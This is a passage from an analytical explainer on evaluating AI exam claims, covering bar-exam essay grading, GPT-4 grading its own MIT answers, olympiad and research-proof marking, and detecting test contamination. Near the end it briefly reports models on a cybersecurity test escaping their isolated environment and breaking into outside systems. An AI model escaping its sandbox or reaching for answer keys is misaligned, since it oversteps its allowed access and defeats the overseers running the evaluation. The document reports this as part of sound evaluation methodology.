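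They repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, whose grades ranged from B+ to A+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the model did not noticeably outperform o3. They suggest that progress may have stalled, though they admit that the sample is small. Grades are also a poor way to detect further progress in a model that already gets some A+s, because A+ is the highest grade.

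Multiple-choice scores have risen too. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release for a competing product, reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions. A model that missed 23 would score 88.5%, well above GPT-4's 75.7%.

A model's multiple-choice score depends heavily on the number of options, so the gap between that score and its essay score does too. For *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a test from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and varied the number of options while keeping the questions the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. On the test's written questions, GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100, with other AI models as graders. The best multiple-choice score with 16 options was GPT-5.2's 53%.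 These figures don't show that models are better at written questions than at multiple choice, because an essay mark out of 100 and a percentage of correct choices are on different scales. Percentiles would make them comparable, but the university's rules kept student results out of the data.

AI answers on other written tests have been strong but uneven. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), which uses written questions from the Greek bar exam, the best model scored 8.4 out of 10 against a pass mark of 6. All 13 models did worst at citing the right articles of law. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which law professors judged answers to 40 contract law questions without knowing who wrote them. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of those by other professors.

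Written work is therefore no longer an obvious weakness of the best models on law exams, though they still make occasional serious mistakes and cite sources poorly. It is harder to say whether the gap between their written and multiple-choice results has closed completely, because none of these studies ranks both kinds of answer against the same people.

### When the total is the right number

States judge human candidates on the total score, so marking a model down for its written half may seem unfair. NCBE (2020) defended the combined score against criticism from a New York State Bar Association task force. It argued that the two halves correlate strongly and that the total is reliable enough for high-stakes decisions, although written scores are less reliable than multiple-choice scores.

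The written half of the bar exam is too short to be scored reliably on its own. Case (2008) calculated in *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* that a separate pass mark for the essays would require about 27 questions and 13.5 hours of testing to be reliable enough. The real exam has six essays in three hours. A separate pass mark for the practical tasks would require 33 hours of testing.

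This also limits what anyone can conclude from GPT-4's written percentile. Reliability measures how consistently a test would rank the same people if they took a second, similar version. Albanese gives an average reliability of 0.73 for the written half in July 2015, and testers normally want at least 0.90 for a high-stakes decision. For a person, 0.73 implies a typical error of 17.7 × √(1 − 0.73), or about nine points. If the same error applies to GPT-4, its written work could rank from about the 24th to the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

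But the argument for using the total also depends on how closely the skills go together in people. Case found that multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.58 with essay scores and 0.38 with scores on the practical tasks. Correcting for measurement error raised these to 0.78 and 0.58. A high total is therefore decent evidence that a person writes competently about law, but weaker evidence that she can handle a practical task. These correlations come from human candidates and may not hold for a model with different strengths.

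The total score is the right number for deciding whether a model would have earned a licence or has overtaken an earlier model on the whole exam. It is a poor guide to how well the model would do a job that resembles only one part of the exam. A law firm that wanted GPT-4 to draft memos in 2023 should have looked at its score on the written half, despite the wide margin of error, and ignored its 79th percentile result on multiple choice.

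## Checking how the answers were graded

Two people graded the written half of GPT-4's bar exam, so the score of 140 for that half depends on how strict they were as well as on what GPT-4 wrote. The multiple-choice half is easier to check, because a program can compare the answers with a key. When Martínez put those questions to GPT-4 another 50 times, its average accuracy was 75.6%, almost exactly what the original testers had reported.

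### How states grade bar essays, and how the testers did it

Bar examiners take care to make a 4 from one grader mean the same as a 4 from another. According to Martínez, NCBE supplies grading guidelines for each essay and a sheet on which the drafters set out the issues and analysis they expect. Graders also take standardized training. Before grading real scripts, all the graders in a jurisdiction blindly mark the same 30 calibration essays. They first rank the essays by quality and then mark each one, to make sure they agree on what earns a 5.

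Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays much more informally. Two of the four researchers, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, reviewed the answers and debated each mark. They report no rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which states publish from real candidates. Maryland's examiners describe theirs as successful answers that are neither average nor necessarily perfect. Martínez points out that the marks these sample answers received are unclear, so a grader who thinks GPT-4's essay is nearly as good as the sample can't tell whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

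The two graders also knew, at least at first, that they were reading a model's work. They settled the marks together, so there is no measure of how much their marks would have differed if each had graded alone.

The testers also changed the questions. They gave GPT-4 the essay questions one part at a time and lightly reworded each part into a complete sentence. For the practical tasks, they cut the memo of instructions down to one request per prompt, so GPT-4 did the first task in four pieces. The rewording probably didn't reveal any of the law being tested. The splitting matters more, because a human candidate has 30 minutes for a whole essay and has to decide how much time to give each part. The graders were comparing separate, fuller answers with essays that people had written in one go.

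Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce NCBE's process, but they give several reasons to trust their marks. They say they marked conservatively, and that outside peers who saw selected answers rated them as high or higher. They also put all the answers online with a mark for every part, and invited readers to judge for themselves. The marks don't look uniformly lenient, since the lowest went to clear legal errors, such as a wrong calculation of who should receive the assets of an invalid trust.

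Publishing the answers is the best of these defences, because a trained bar grader with the official guidelines could settle the dispute by regrading them. The outside peers' review is less reassuring, because they saw only a selection and, if they had no rubric either, could easily have shared the same mistaken standard. But Martínez shows only that the grading procedure was loose. He didn't have the essays regraded, so he has no evidence that the marks were too high.

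Converting marks to points adds more uncertainty. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70% of the available marks, so the testers gave it 140 of the 200 points. On the real exam, the points also depend on how other candidates did, because NCBE converts written marks to the multiple-choice scale. Suppose a state's candidates averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. GPT-4's 4.2 would then be half a standard deviation above average and convert to about 149 points. If the candidates had averaged 4.6, it would convert to about 131.

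### What nine points would change

Martínez also uses a nine-point error to show how much the result depends on the grading. On the testers' scale, that is only about a quarter of a mark per answer. The table applies his estimates for first-time takers to several possible written scores.

| Written score | Average mark out of 6 | Total | Written percentile | Overall percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
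| 149 | 4.5 | 307 | about 62nd | about 71st |
| 140 (as reported) | 4.2 | 298 | 42nd | 62nd |
| 131 | 3.9 | 289 | 24th | about 52nd |
| 115 | 3.5 | 273 | 5th | about 34th |

If the graders were a quarter of a mark too generous, GPT-4's written percentile would fall by 18 points and its overall percentile by only about ten. Martínez writes that losing nine points would drop GPT-4's "estimated relative performance" to the 24th percentile of first-timers. That figure matches his estimates for the essays alone, although his wording suggests the whole exam.

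The graders' own account suggests they may have been a quarter of a mark too strict. If so, GPT-4 would be at about the 71st percentile overall. The disputed grading could therefore change GPT-4's overall rank by about ten percentile points in either direction, roughly half as much as the choice between the February and July charts.

The claim that GPT-4 passed is much more secure than the claim about its rank. GPT-4 would have had to score more than 25 points lower to fail even in Arizona, where the pass mark is 273. The graders would have had to be too generous by more than three-quarters of a mark on every answer, which is unlikely for two experienced lawyers who were trying to be strict.

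### When the model marks its own work

A few months after the bar exam result, another claim about GPT-4 appeared that depended far more on how the answers were graded. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 had achieved "a perfect solve rate" on 288 questions from Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). They had collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses and chosen the 288 at random from those that had solutions and no images. A Chronicle of Higher Education article, quoted in iSchools' *News Feature*, went further, saying the study had found that ChatGPT could complete MIT's undergraduate curriculum in these subjects "with 100-percent accuracy".

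GPT-4 graded its own answers. It received the question, the correct solution and its answer, and gave a mark from 0 to 5. Any answer with a 5 counted as solved. The remaining questions went back to GPT-4 with a different kind of prompt, and it marked the new answers in the same way.

| Stage | Share of the 288 questions solved |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 90% |
| With three similar questions and their solutions as examples | 93% |
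| With a request to reason step by step | 95% |
| After criticizing and revising its answers | 97% |
| Answering in the role of various experts | 100% |

A student under these rules would hand in the exam, find out which answers were wrong, and redo only those until every answer was right. The 90% figure is the one to compare with a person's single attempt, but it still depends on GPT-4's marking.

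The retries also made any grading errors accumulate in GPT-4's favour, because a question was retried after a failing grade but not after a passing one. Suppose GPT-4, when grading, passed one wrong answer in ten. A question it could not solve would have a 10% chance of counting as solved after one attempt, but a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance after five. The final stage tried several experts, so some questions probably had more than five attempts.

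Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon reran the test in *What follows is a critical analysis*, giving GPT-4 only the question and having people mark the answers. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, while the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Even if all the rest count as correct, GPT-4 solved 68%, which is 22 points below its score when it graded itself. The students had not finished checking their grades, and a sample of 96 has a margin of error of about ten points. Some of the gap may also come from GPT-4 giving different answers the second time. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

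The students mainly objected that GPT-4 had in effect been given the answers to a significant part of the test just beforehand. They also found ten questions that were impossible to solve, according to Wccftech, a technology news site. Those questions made up 3.5% of the test, so an accurate grader could have awarded at most about 96.5%. The perfect score should therefore have made readers suspect the grading before anyone checked the answers.

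Newer models can still be lenient graders. *QEDBench* (2026) compares the marks that AI judges and people give to university-level proofs. Some AI judges were too generous, and Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores by up to 0.36 on average. Human graders gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.50 in graph theory and GPT-5 Pro an average of 0.74, so an error of 0.36 in Claude's favour could reverse their ranking. AI grading is reasonable when there are too many answers for people to read, provided that people also mark a random sample and the developer reports how their marks differ from the AI's.

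### Marking answers and marking proofs

Some mathematics contests require only a numerical answer, which a program can check, but olympiads require proofs. A model can reach the right answer through an argument that would earn a student almost no marks in an olympiad. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade models' full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models that did well in contests with numerical answers scored below 5%, or about two points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added later, did best with about 25%. When the researchers asked AI models to grade the same solutions, the marks were up to twenty times too high.

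The Sociable reports that in July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade the proofs, and they had to agree on every mark. A Google DeepMind system also scored 35, but the olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs.

This difference matters because the threshold for gold that year was 35, so losing a single mark would have meant silver. The coordinators decide how many marks a student loses for a small gap in a proof, and OpenAI's graders had to estimate that. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps, and DeepMind's result made OpenAI's more believable. But only DeepMind could say that its system had won gold by the standard the students faced.

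A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks on the 2026 olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). One unjustified step in any of the six proofs could lose a mark and so rule out a perfect score. Readers can compare these scores directly with the contestants' if the olympiad's coordinators awarded them, but if the companies chose the graders, the results have the same weakness as OpenAI's in 2025.

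### Blind marking of the Chinese entrance exam

Another test from 2026 used better grading than the bar exam study but had less reliable questions. Eight models took China's university entrance exam in June, and the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reported the results in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Two senior teachers independently marked the essays and other long answers using the official criteria, without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the top score in the science track, with 708 out of 750. The newspaper says this would put them among the top students whose results Guangdong province withholds.

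The newspaper also gives reasons for some of the marks, which is useful because another teacher can disagree with those reasons. The best Chinese essay got 57 out of 60, losing one mark for its length and two for a weak ending and an ordinary central idea. The worst got 53, partly because it listed examples without going into detail. In mathematics, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on a hard question for using university notation.

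Blind marking prevents a teacher from favouring one model over another, but it doesn't make the teachers as strict as the people who mark the real exam. All the scripts came from models, so two lenient teachers could have agreed perfectly and still given every model too many marks. The comparison between models would still be valid, but the models might look better than they should against Guangdong's top students. Mixing in some human scripts with known official marks would have revealed any such leniency.

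The newspaper pieced the questions together from versions circulating online and says they may not match the real papers exactly. For geography, it used Shandong province's paper because it did not have all of Guangdong's. Every model answered the same questions, so this also affects the comparison with students more than the comparison between models.

### First Proof and the six or seven problems

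Research mathematics has no official marking scheme, so specialists judge proofs. A project called First Proof applies this method to AI-written proofs, using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and companies assessed their own results. OpenAI initially thought its model's proof for the second problem was probably correct, but accepted that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still believed at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct.

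For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. At least two referees read each proof, without knowing which system had written it. The editors used their reports to give each proof one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Referees had to separate minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the correction.

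The results depend heavily on where the pass line is. The table counts the official verdicts at three possible lines.

| System | Flawless only | Flawless or minor revisions (official pass) | Major revisions also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

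Howlett (2026), in the Scientific American article *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, wrote that the best system had solved "six or seven" problems and attributed the uncertainty to proofs near the pass line. According to the official verdicts, ProofCouncil solved six. It submitted nothing for another problem because of repeated errors in its connection to OpenAI's models. The organisers think it could plausibly have solved that one, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. The four systems also solved seven problems between them, which may have added to the confusion.

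ProofCouncil's developers had the most to gain from the higher number, but they count six in *ProofCouncil* (2026). Six is the right figure for the system's performance on the test. Someone forecasting what the system can do without technical faults could reasonably use seven, as long as they say that one of the seven is a guess.

Referees often disagreed over the details. To get a set of proofs with settled verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one error-ridden system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of the 39. Many of the disagreements did not change the number of proofs that passed. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's first proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both verdicts count as passes.

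The graders had to be specialists because several proofs contained errors that other readers could have missed. In one, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to find this error. In another, the model invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. A grader who checked only whether the argument followed from its citations could have passed both proofs.

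A pass also didn't mean that a journal would have accepted the proof. A journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution to a geometry problem, because it copied parts of a published paper almost line by line without citing it. The solution passed because the organisers had told referees to rate any correct, comprehensible proof as needing no more than minor revisions, however bad its citations were. This rule makes sense for testing whether a system can find a valid proof, but the score is then a poor measure of whether it can write a publishable paper.

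No group of people sat the same test, so these scores have no percentile. Seven out of ten is a better result on these problems than Howlett's C– suggests, because that grade comes from a school scale on which seven out of ten is mediocre. The mathematicians who solved these problems, each working in their own field, needed between a few hours and several months.

The third round, released in October 2026, changed the scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that referees could give a wrong proof a negative mark, while a blank answer or one presented as partial scored zero. This discourages systems from submitting plausible nonsense that experts then have to read. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted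 Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Some of the rise from six to nine in four months is surely rapid progress, but both the problems and the marking scheme were new. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

*Continual Graph Memory* also tests its own system, Ansatz, on the third-round problems, using a language model to compare the results with the published answers. It states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. They therefore shouldn't be ranked with the referees' scores, even though the problems are the same.

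### What to ask about the grading

Before accepting a rank that depends on written answers, a reader should find out:

- who graded the answers, and whether the developer chose or employed them;
- whether they used the marking scheme and training that produced the human scores, or only sample answers;
- whether they knew which answers came from a model, and whether they also marked human scripts with known scores;
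- how far they disagreed before they settled on a mark;
- how many answers to each question they saw, and whether a failed answer got another attempt;
- what counted as correct, and how the result would change with a stricter or more lenient line;
- whether the answers and marks are public, so that someone else can regrade them.

Developers rarely provide all of this. When the marking scheme or the graders' level of agreement is missing, the reader can raise and lower the written score by a plausible error, as with the nine points on the bar exam, and use the resulting range of percentiles. If an AI model did the grading and no person checked a sample, the reader has no good way to choose the size of the error and should give the rank very little weight.

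## Checking whether the model had seen the questions

OpenAI found text from 39% of its LSAT questions in GPT-4's training data. When the company left those questions out, GPT-4's result rose from about the 88th percentile to about the 97th. Contamination is expected to inflate scores, so removing those questions should have lowered the result or left it unchanged.

OpenAI could search its own training data. Outsiders usually can't, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. They compare its results on old and new questions, reword the questions, or ask it to reproduce parts of a test from memory. All of these methods can miss contamination, and most can also give false positives.

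### Searching the training data

OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data. It then took three random 50-character strings from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. It recalculated GPT-4's score using only the remaining questions.

| Exam | Questions matched | Percentile on all questions | Percentile without matched questions |
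|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Writing | 100% | ~54th | none |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 8th–22nd | none |
| AP English Language | 79% | 14th–44th | none |
| AP US History | 73% | 89th–100th | 89th–100th |
| LSAT | 39% | ~88th | ~97th |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | ~80th | ~85th |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | ~99th | ~99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | ~90th | ~90th |
| Codeforces | 0% | below 5th | below 5th |

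OpenAI could recalculate 31 of its 34 results. Of these, 26 stayed the same and only one, SAT Math, got worse. The three it could not recalculate were the writing-heavy exams at the top of the table, where every essay question matched, so no clean total was possible. OpenAI's policy of reporting the lower of the two scores therefore had no effect on those exams. This probably matters little for GRE Writing, because seeing an essay topic in advance helps much less than seeing the answer to a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4 reached only the 54th percentile.

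GPT-4's LSAT result rose when the matching questions were removed because it had done worse on them. It answered 25 of those 39 correctly (64%), compared with 51 of the other 61 (84%). The matching questions may have been harder. Chance could also explain part of the gap, especially since some LSAT questions come in groups that share a passage. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, points out that no human has ever taken an LSAT with 39% of the questions missing. The 97th percentile is valid only if people would have found the shortened test exactly as hard as the full one. The 88th is therefore the better figure, even though it includes the suspect questions.

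A match doesn't show that the training data included the answer. OpenAI searched for the text of the question and its background material but ignored the answers, so a web page with the question and no solution would count as a match, as would an article that the exam had quoted as a reading passage.

The search can also miss questions that did leak. Changing one word rarely hides a question. If someone replaces a six-letter word in the middle of a 300-character question, each random 50-character string has about a 22% chance of including the change, and all three include it only about 1% of the time. But if every stretch of 50 characters contains a change, no string can match. In the AI Snake Oil article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the method because it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had been changed.

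Training on such rewritten questions can raise a model's score a great deal. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes models that reached GPT-4's level on MMLU and two other tests after training on reworded versions of the test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions with the same content as test items but different wording. The models also improved on other items from the same test, sometimes by as much as if they had trained on exact copies, but they did not improve on related tests.

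That last finding undermines OpenAI's method of removing the matched questions and rescoring, which works only if exposure helps just with the questions the model saw. If it also helps with the rest of the exam, the "clean" score is inflated too, and the two scores can agree even though both are too high. OpenAI concluded from the small differences between the scores that contamination had little effect on its results. Those differences are good evidence that GPT-4 had no great advantage on questions it had seen exact copies of, but they don't rule out a general boost from seeing similar ones.

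The bar exam's 0% has the same limitation. OpenAI's detailed table also lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, but 400 is the exam's maximum score, so the table doesn't show how many bar questions OpenAI searched for. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the bar questions leaked, and the revisions to GPT-4's bar percentile don't depend on whether they did.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

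A model can't have memorized questions written after its training data ends, so a sudden drop in its scores at that date suggests that the older questions were in the data. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. AI Snake Oil tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. A change in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large drop within a week.

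*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) reports a similarly sharp fall after September 2021 for Codeforces problems of every difficulty.

A before-and-after comparison over several years can mislead because the newer problems may be harder. To address this, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, took 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Problems that appeared more often had more chances to get into the training data. If models did better on those problems only because popular problems are easier, the GitHub count should have predicted success on new problems as well as old ones.

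GitHub mentions predicted GPT-4's success only on problems from before its training cutoff. For those problems, each unit increase in the logarithm of mentions raised the odds of GPT-4's code passing a test case by 4.5%, after adjusting for difficulty. For later problems, the estimated increase was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4% either way. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned from copies of the old problems, but it doesn't measure how much the old scores were inflated. The effect of each unit was also small, since a 4.5% rise in the odds turns a 50% chance of passing into about 51%.

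Roberts and colleagues ran the same test on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. For the 765 older puzzles, the same increase in GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of success by 47.8%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 60%. GPT-4 solved none of the 72 newer puzzles. That result is suspicious, but without any successes the researchers could not test whether GitHub mentions still mattered, so the newer puzzles provide a weaker check than the Codeforces problems do.

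These findings concern different problems from the ones behind OpenAI's report of 0% contamination for Codeforces. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests, and AI Snake Oil accepts that contamination did not affect that result. GPT-4's rank below the 5th percentile is therefore one of the figures in OpenAI's table less affected by contamination, though its rating also depends on how OpenAI simulated the contests. The 0% applies only to those ten contests, so GPT-4 may still have seen other Codeforces problems. If OpenAI had used contests from 2020, the model would probably have ranked much higher, and readers would have mistaken memorization for skill.

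Later models showed the same pattern. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 612 programming problems published between May 2023 and August 2024. On problems from the website LeetCode, a DeepSeek model's scores fell sharply after August 2023, and GPT-4o's fell a few months later, close to its own training cutoff. Harder problems can't easily explain this, because they would have lowered both models' scores at the same time.

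Date comparisons can also miss contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model rewrite 400 of the LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the clear fall in scores after the cutoff disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also tested models on questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Scores were usually lower for papers from after the cutoff when models filled in words removed from the abstracts. When the questions were new reasoning questions that a model had written from the papers, average scores were about two points higher after the cutoff. They conclude that the lack of a fall does not show that a model is uncontaminated.

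*InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden fall in performance on newer programming problems for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, which is mildly reassuring. However, each point on its graph is an average over all problems from a given year onward, so a fall that affected only the newest problems would hardly show until the end of the curve. There are also few newer problems to compare with when a model's training data is very recent.

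### Rewording the questions

A model that has memorized a question's wording may fail when the question is reworded, even though a person who understands the question should still be able to answer it. Unlike a date comparison, a rewording test works on exams whose questions were all published at the same time.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried rewording 100 MMLU questions in six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, a plain paraphrase and one with indirect references, which describe a person or thing through a related fact or event instead of naming it. Six models, including GPT-4o, then answered the originals and both new versions.

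| Version | Average accuracy | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | |
| Paraphrase | 56.4% | −5.1 points |
| Indirect reference | 54.5% | −7.0 points |

The 7.0-point drop reported in the paper's abstract is a poor measure of memorization because the indirect references probably made the questions harder. Someone who reads "the case that established judicial review" has to work out which case that is before answering. Human candidates would presumably lose some points too, but none took the test. The paraphrases avoid this extra step, so their 5.1-point drop is a fairer measure.

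The drop of 19.8 points in law is even less reliable. It also comes from the indirect version, and with about 17 questions per subject, it amounts to between three and four questions. Legal wording is precise, so a small change can alter the issue or make the original answer wrong. The paper also reports an average drop of 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, although both averages should describe the same answers. The difference comes from the scores on the original questions, so the subject table, including the figure for law, may overstate the drops.

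GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. It may have made some questions clearer in general, or only clearer to itself. Either way, the rewording changed more than the model's chance of recognizing the text.

Testers can correct for changes in difficulty by giving both versions to a clean model, meaning one that has not seen the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026) did this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. Clean models lost about 21 points when the wording changed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short text. Without that comparison, a tester would have wrongly concluded that all of them had seen the test. Reddy M and Karmakar had no clean model, so they couldn't separate the effect of memorization from the effect of harder questions.

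Rewording can also fail in the other direction. To measure how much models gain from having seen a test's answers, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks in which nothing in the question revealed the correct option. Two versions of each model then learned the answers to opposite halves of the tasks. On the other half, each version could only guess and got about 25% right. Learning the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

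The average gain was 6.3 points with both the original wording and a paraphrase. A rewording test would have shown almost no difference between the two scores, and a tester would have judged the models clean. These models had learned the link between a label and its answer, which stayed the same when the rest of the wording changed. The result may therefore not apply to a model that has read an exam on the web, but it does show that a model can still benefit from a leaked answer after the wording changes.

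### Asking the model to recall the test

A model's output sometimes shows directly that the model has seen a question. AI Snake Oil gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and the model responded with a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access. GPT-4 could not have worked out the link by reasoning about the problem, so it must have memorized it.

Reddy M and Karmakar's recall tests were less decisive. In one, they hid a wrong answer option from each of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to write it. In the other, they removed one word from each question and asked the models to fill it in. They counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option's words, or the exact missing word. On average, 72.5% of questions met this standard.

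This figure is far higher than the share of questions the models had memorized. The missing word was usually the longest in the question, and a good reader can often guess it from the rest of the sentence. The models also reproduced a hidden answer option exactly for 14.2% of questions. That is better evidence of memorization, but some of those matches were guesses too. For example, if the other three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", anyone can supply the fourth.

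DeepSeek-R1 matched at least half the words of the hidden option in 76.6% of cases, more than any other model, but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as an unusual form of memory. A simpler explanation is that the model gave long answers that happened to contain many of the right words.

### When the model finds the answers during the test

A model that can search the web or read files may find the answers while taking the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat this as a separate type of contamination because it depends on what happened in a particular run, not on the training data. Even a new exam is vulnerable once its answers are online. None of the methods above would detect this, so testers have to cut off the model's access to the answers and read the record of what it did.

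Isolation can fail with very capable models. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Few exam claims involve a break-in, but a developer that reports an exam score for a model with tools should say whether the model could search the web.

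Angulo and colleagues also warn that keeping a test private solves only part of the problem. A private exam may draw on published cases in the model's training data, or follow a pattern so familiar that the model can answer without the reasoning the exam is meant to test. Familiar patterns also help people, who practise on past papers to learn them.

### Why rankings of models can survive contamination

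Contamination may do little harm to comparisons between models. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 publicly released models by their answers to questions from four tests, including MMLU, and then by their answers to reworded versions of those questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

The method could detect uneven contamination. When Xiao and Cheng added models deliberately trained on test questions, one fell 17 places on a mathematics test after the rewording. A second comparison, which used newly written questions instead of paraphrases, gave a correlation of 0.972 among the public models. The result is convincing for these models, but they are old, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Xiao and Cheng warn that a developer could evade the test by training on paraphrases, and that the methods used to train newer reasoning models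 can hide memorization.

The rankings barely changed because any contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts. If leaked questions add seven points to every model's score, the order stays the same, so someone choosing between models can often ignore the contamination.

Someone comparing a model with people can't ignore a seven-point gain from having seen the questions, because the people didn't get that gain. Human candidates practise on old exams, but their official scores come from questions that were new to them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 mostly on past exams and practice books, then ranked it against those official scores. Xiao and Cheng's method can't measure a gain that all the models share, so the high correlation they found doesn't make a model's percentile among humans more reliable.

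### From inflated points to percentiles

The effect on a percentile depends on how tightly human scores cluster around the model's score. GRE Quantitative makes a useful example because OpenAI gives both the conversion formula and several percentiles. The scaled score is

130 + 40 × (share of questions answered correctly)

GPT-4 answered 33 of 40 questions correctly, or 82.5%, for a score of 163, which is at the 80th percentile. To show how the percentile would change if some of those correct answers came from contamination, the table subtracts several amounts of inflation and estimates each new percentile from the other scores in OpenAI's results (161 is at the 75th percentile, 157 at the 62nd and 147 at the 25th).

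| Inflation in raw score | Corrected accuracy | Scaled score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.5% | 163.0 | 80th |
| 3.2 points (Singh's smallest effect) | 79.3% | 161.7 | about 77th |
| 7.0 points (average MMLU drop) | 75.5% | 160.2 | about 72nd |
| 10.7 points (Singh's largest effect) | 71.8% | 158.7 | about 68th |
| 19.8 points (MMLU law drop) | 62.7% | 155.1 | about 55th |

In this part of the scale, one scaled point equals about three percentile points. Each percentage point of inflation adds 0.4 scaled points, or about 1.2 percentile points. These corrections are hypothetical and borrowed from other models and tests. In OpenAI's own check, GPT-4's score on this exam rose to 165 without the matched questions, which gives no sign that the original score was too high.

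Suppose a rival model scored 157 and had the same seven points of inflation. Its corrected score would be 154.2, which would move it from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd. GPT-4 would still be ahead, so the ranking of the two models would be right even though their uncorrected scores overstated how well both did against human test takers.

The same inflation would matter much less on GRE Verbal, where GPT-4 scored 169. Subtracting seven percentage points would leave about 166, still at the 97th percentile, down from the 99th. A forecaster who suspects contamination should therefore subtract a range of plausible amounts from the raw score and convert each result to a percentile, instead of taking a fixed amount off the percentile.

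## Checking attempts, prompts and the length of the exam

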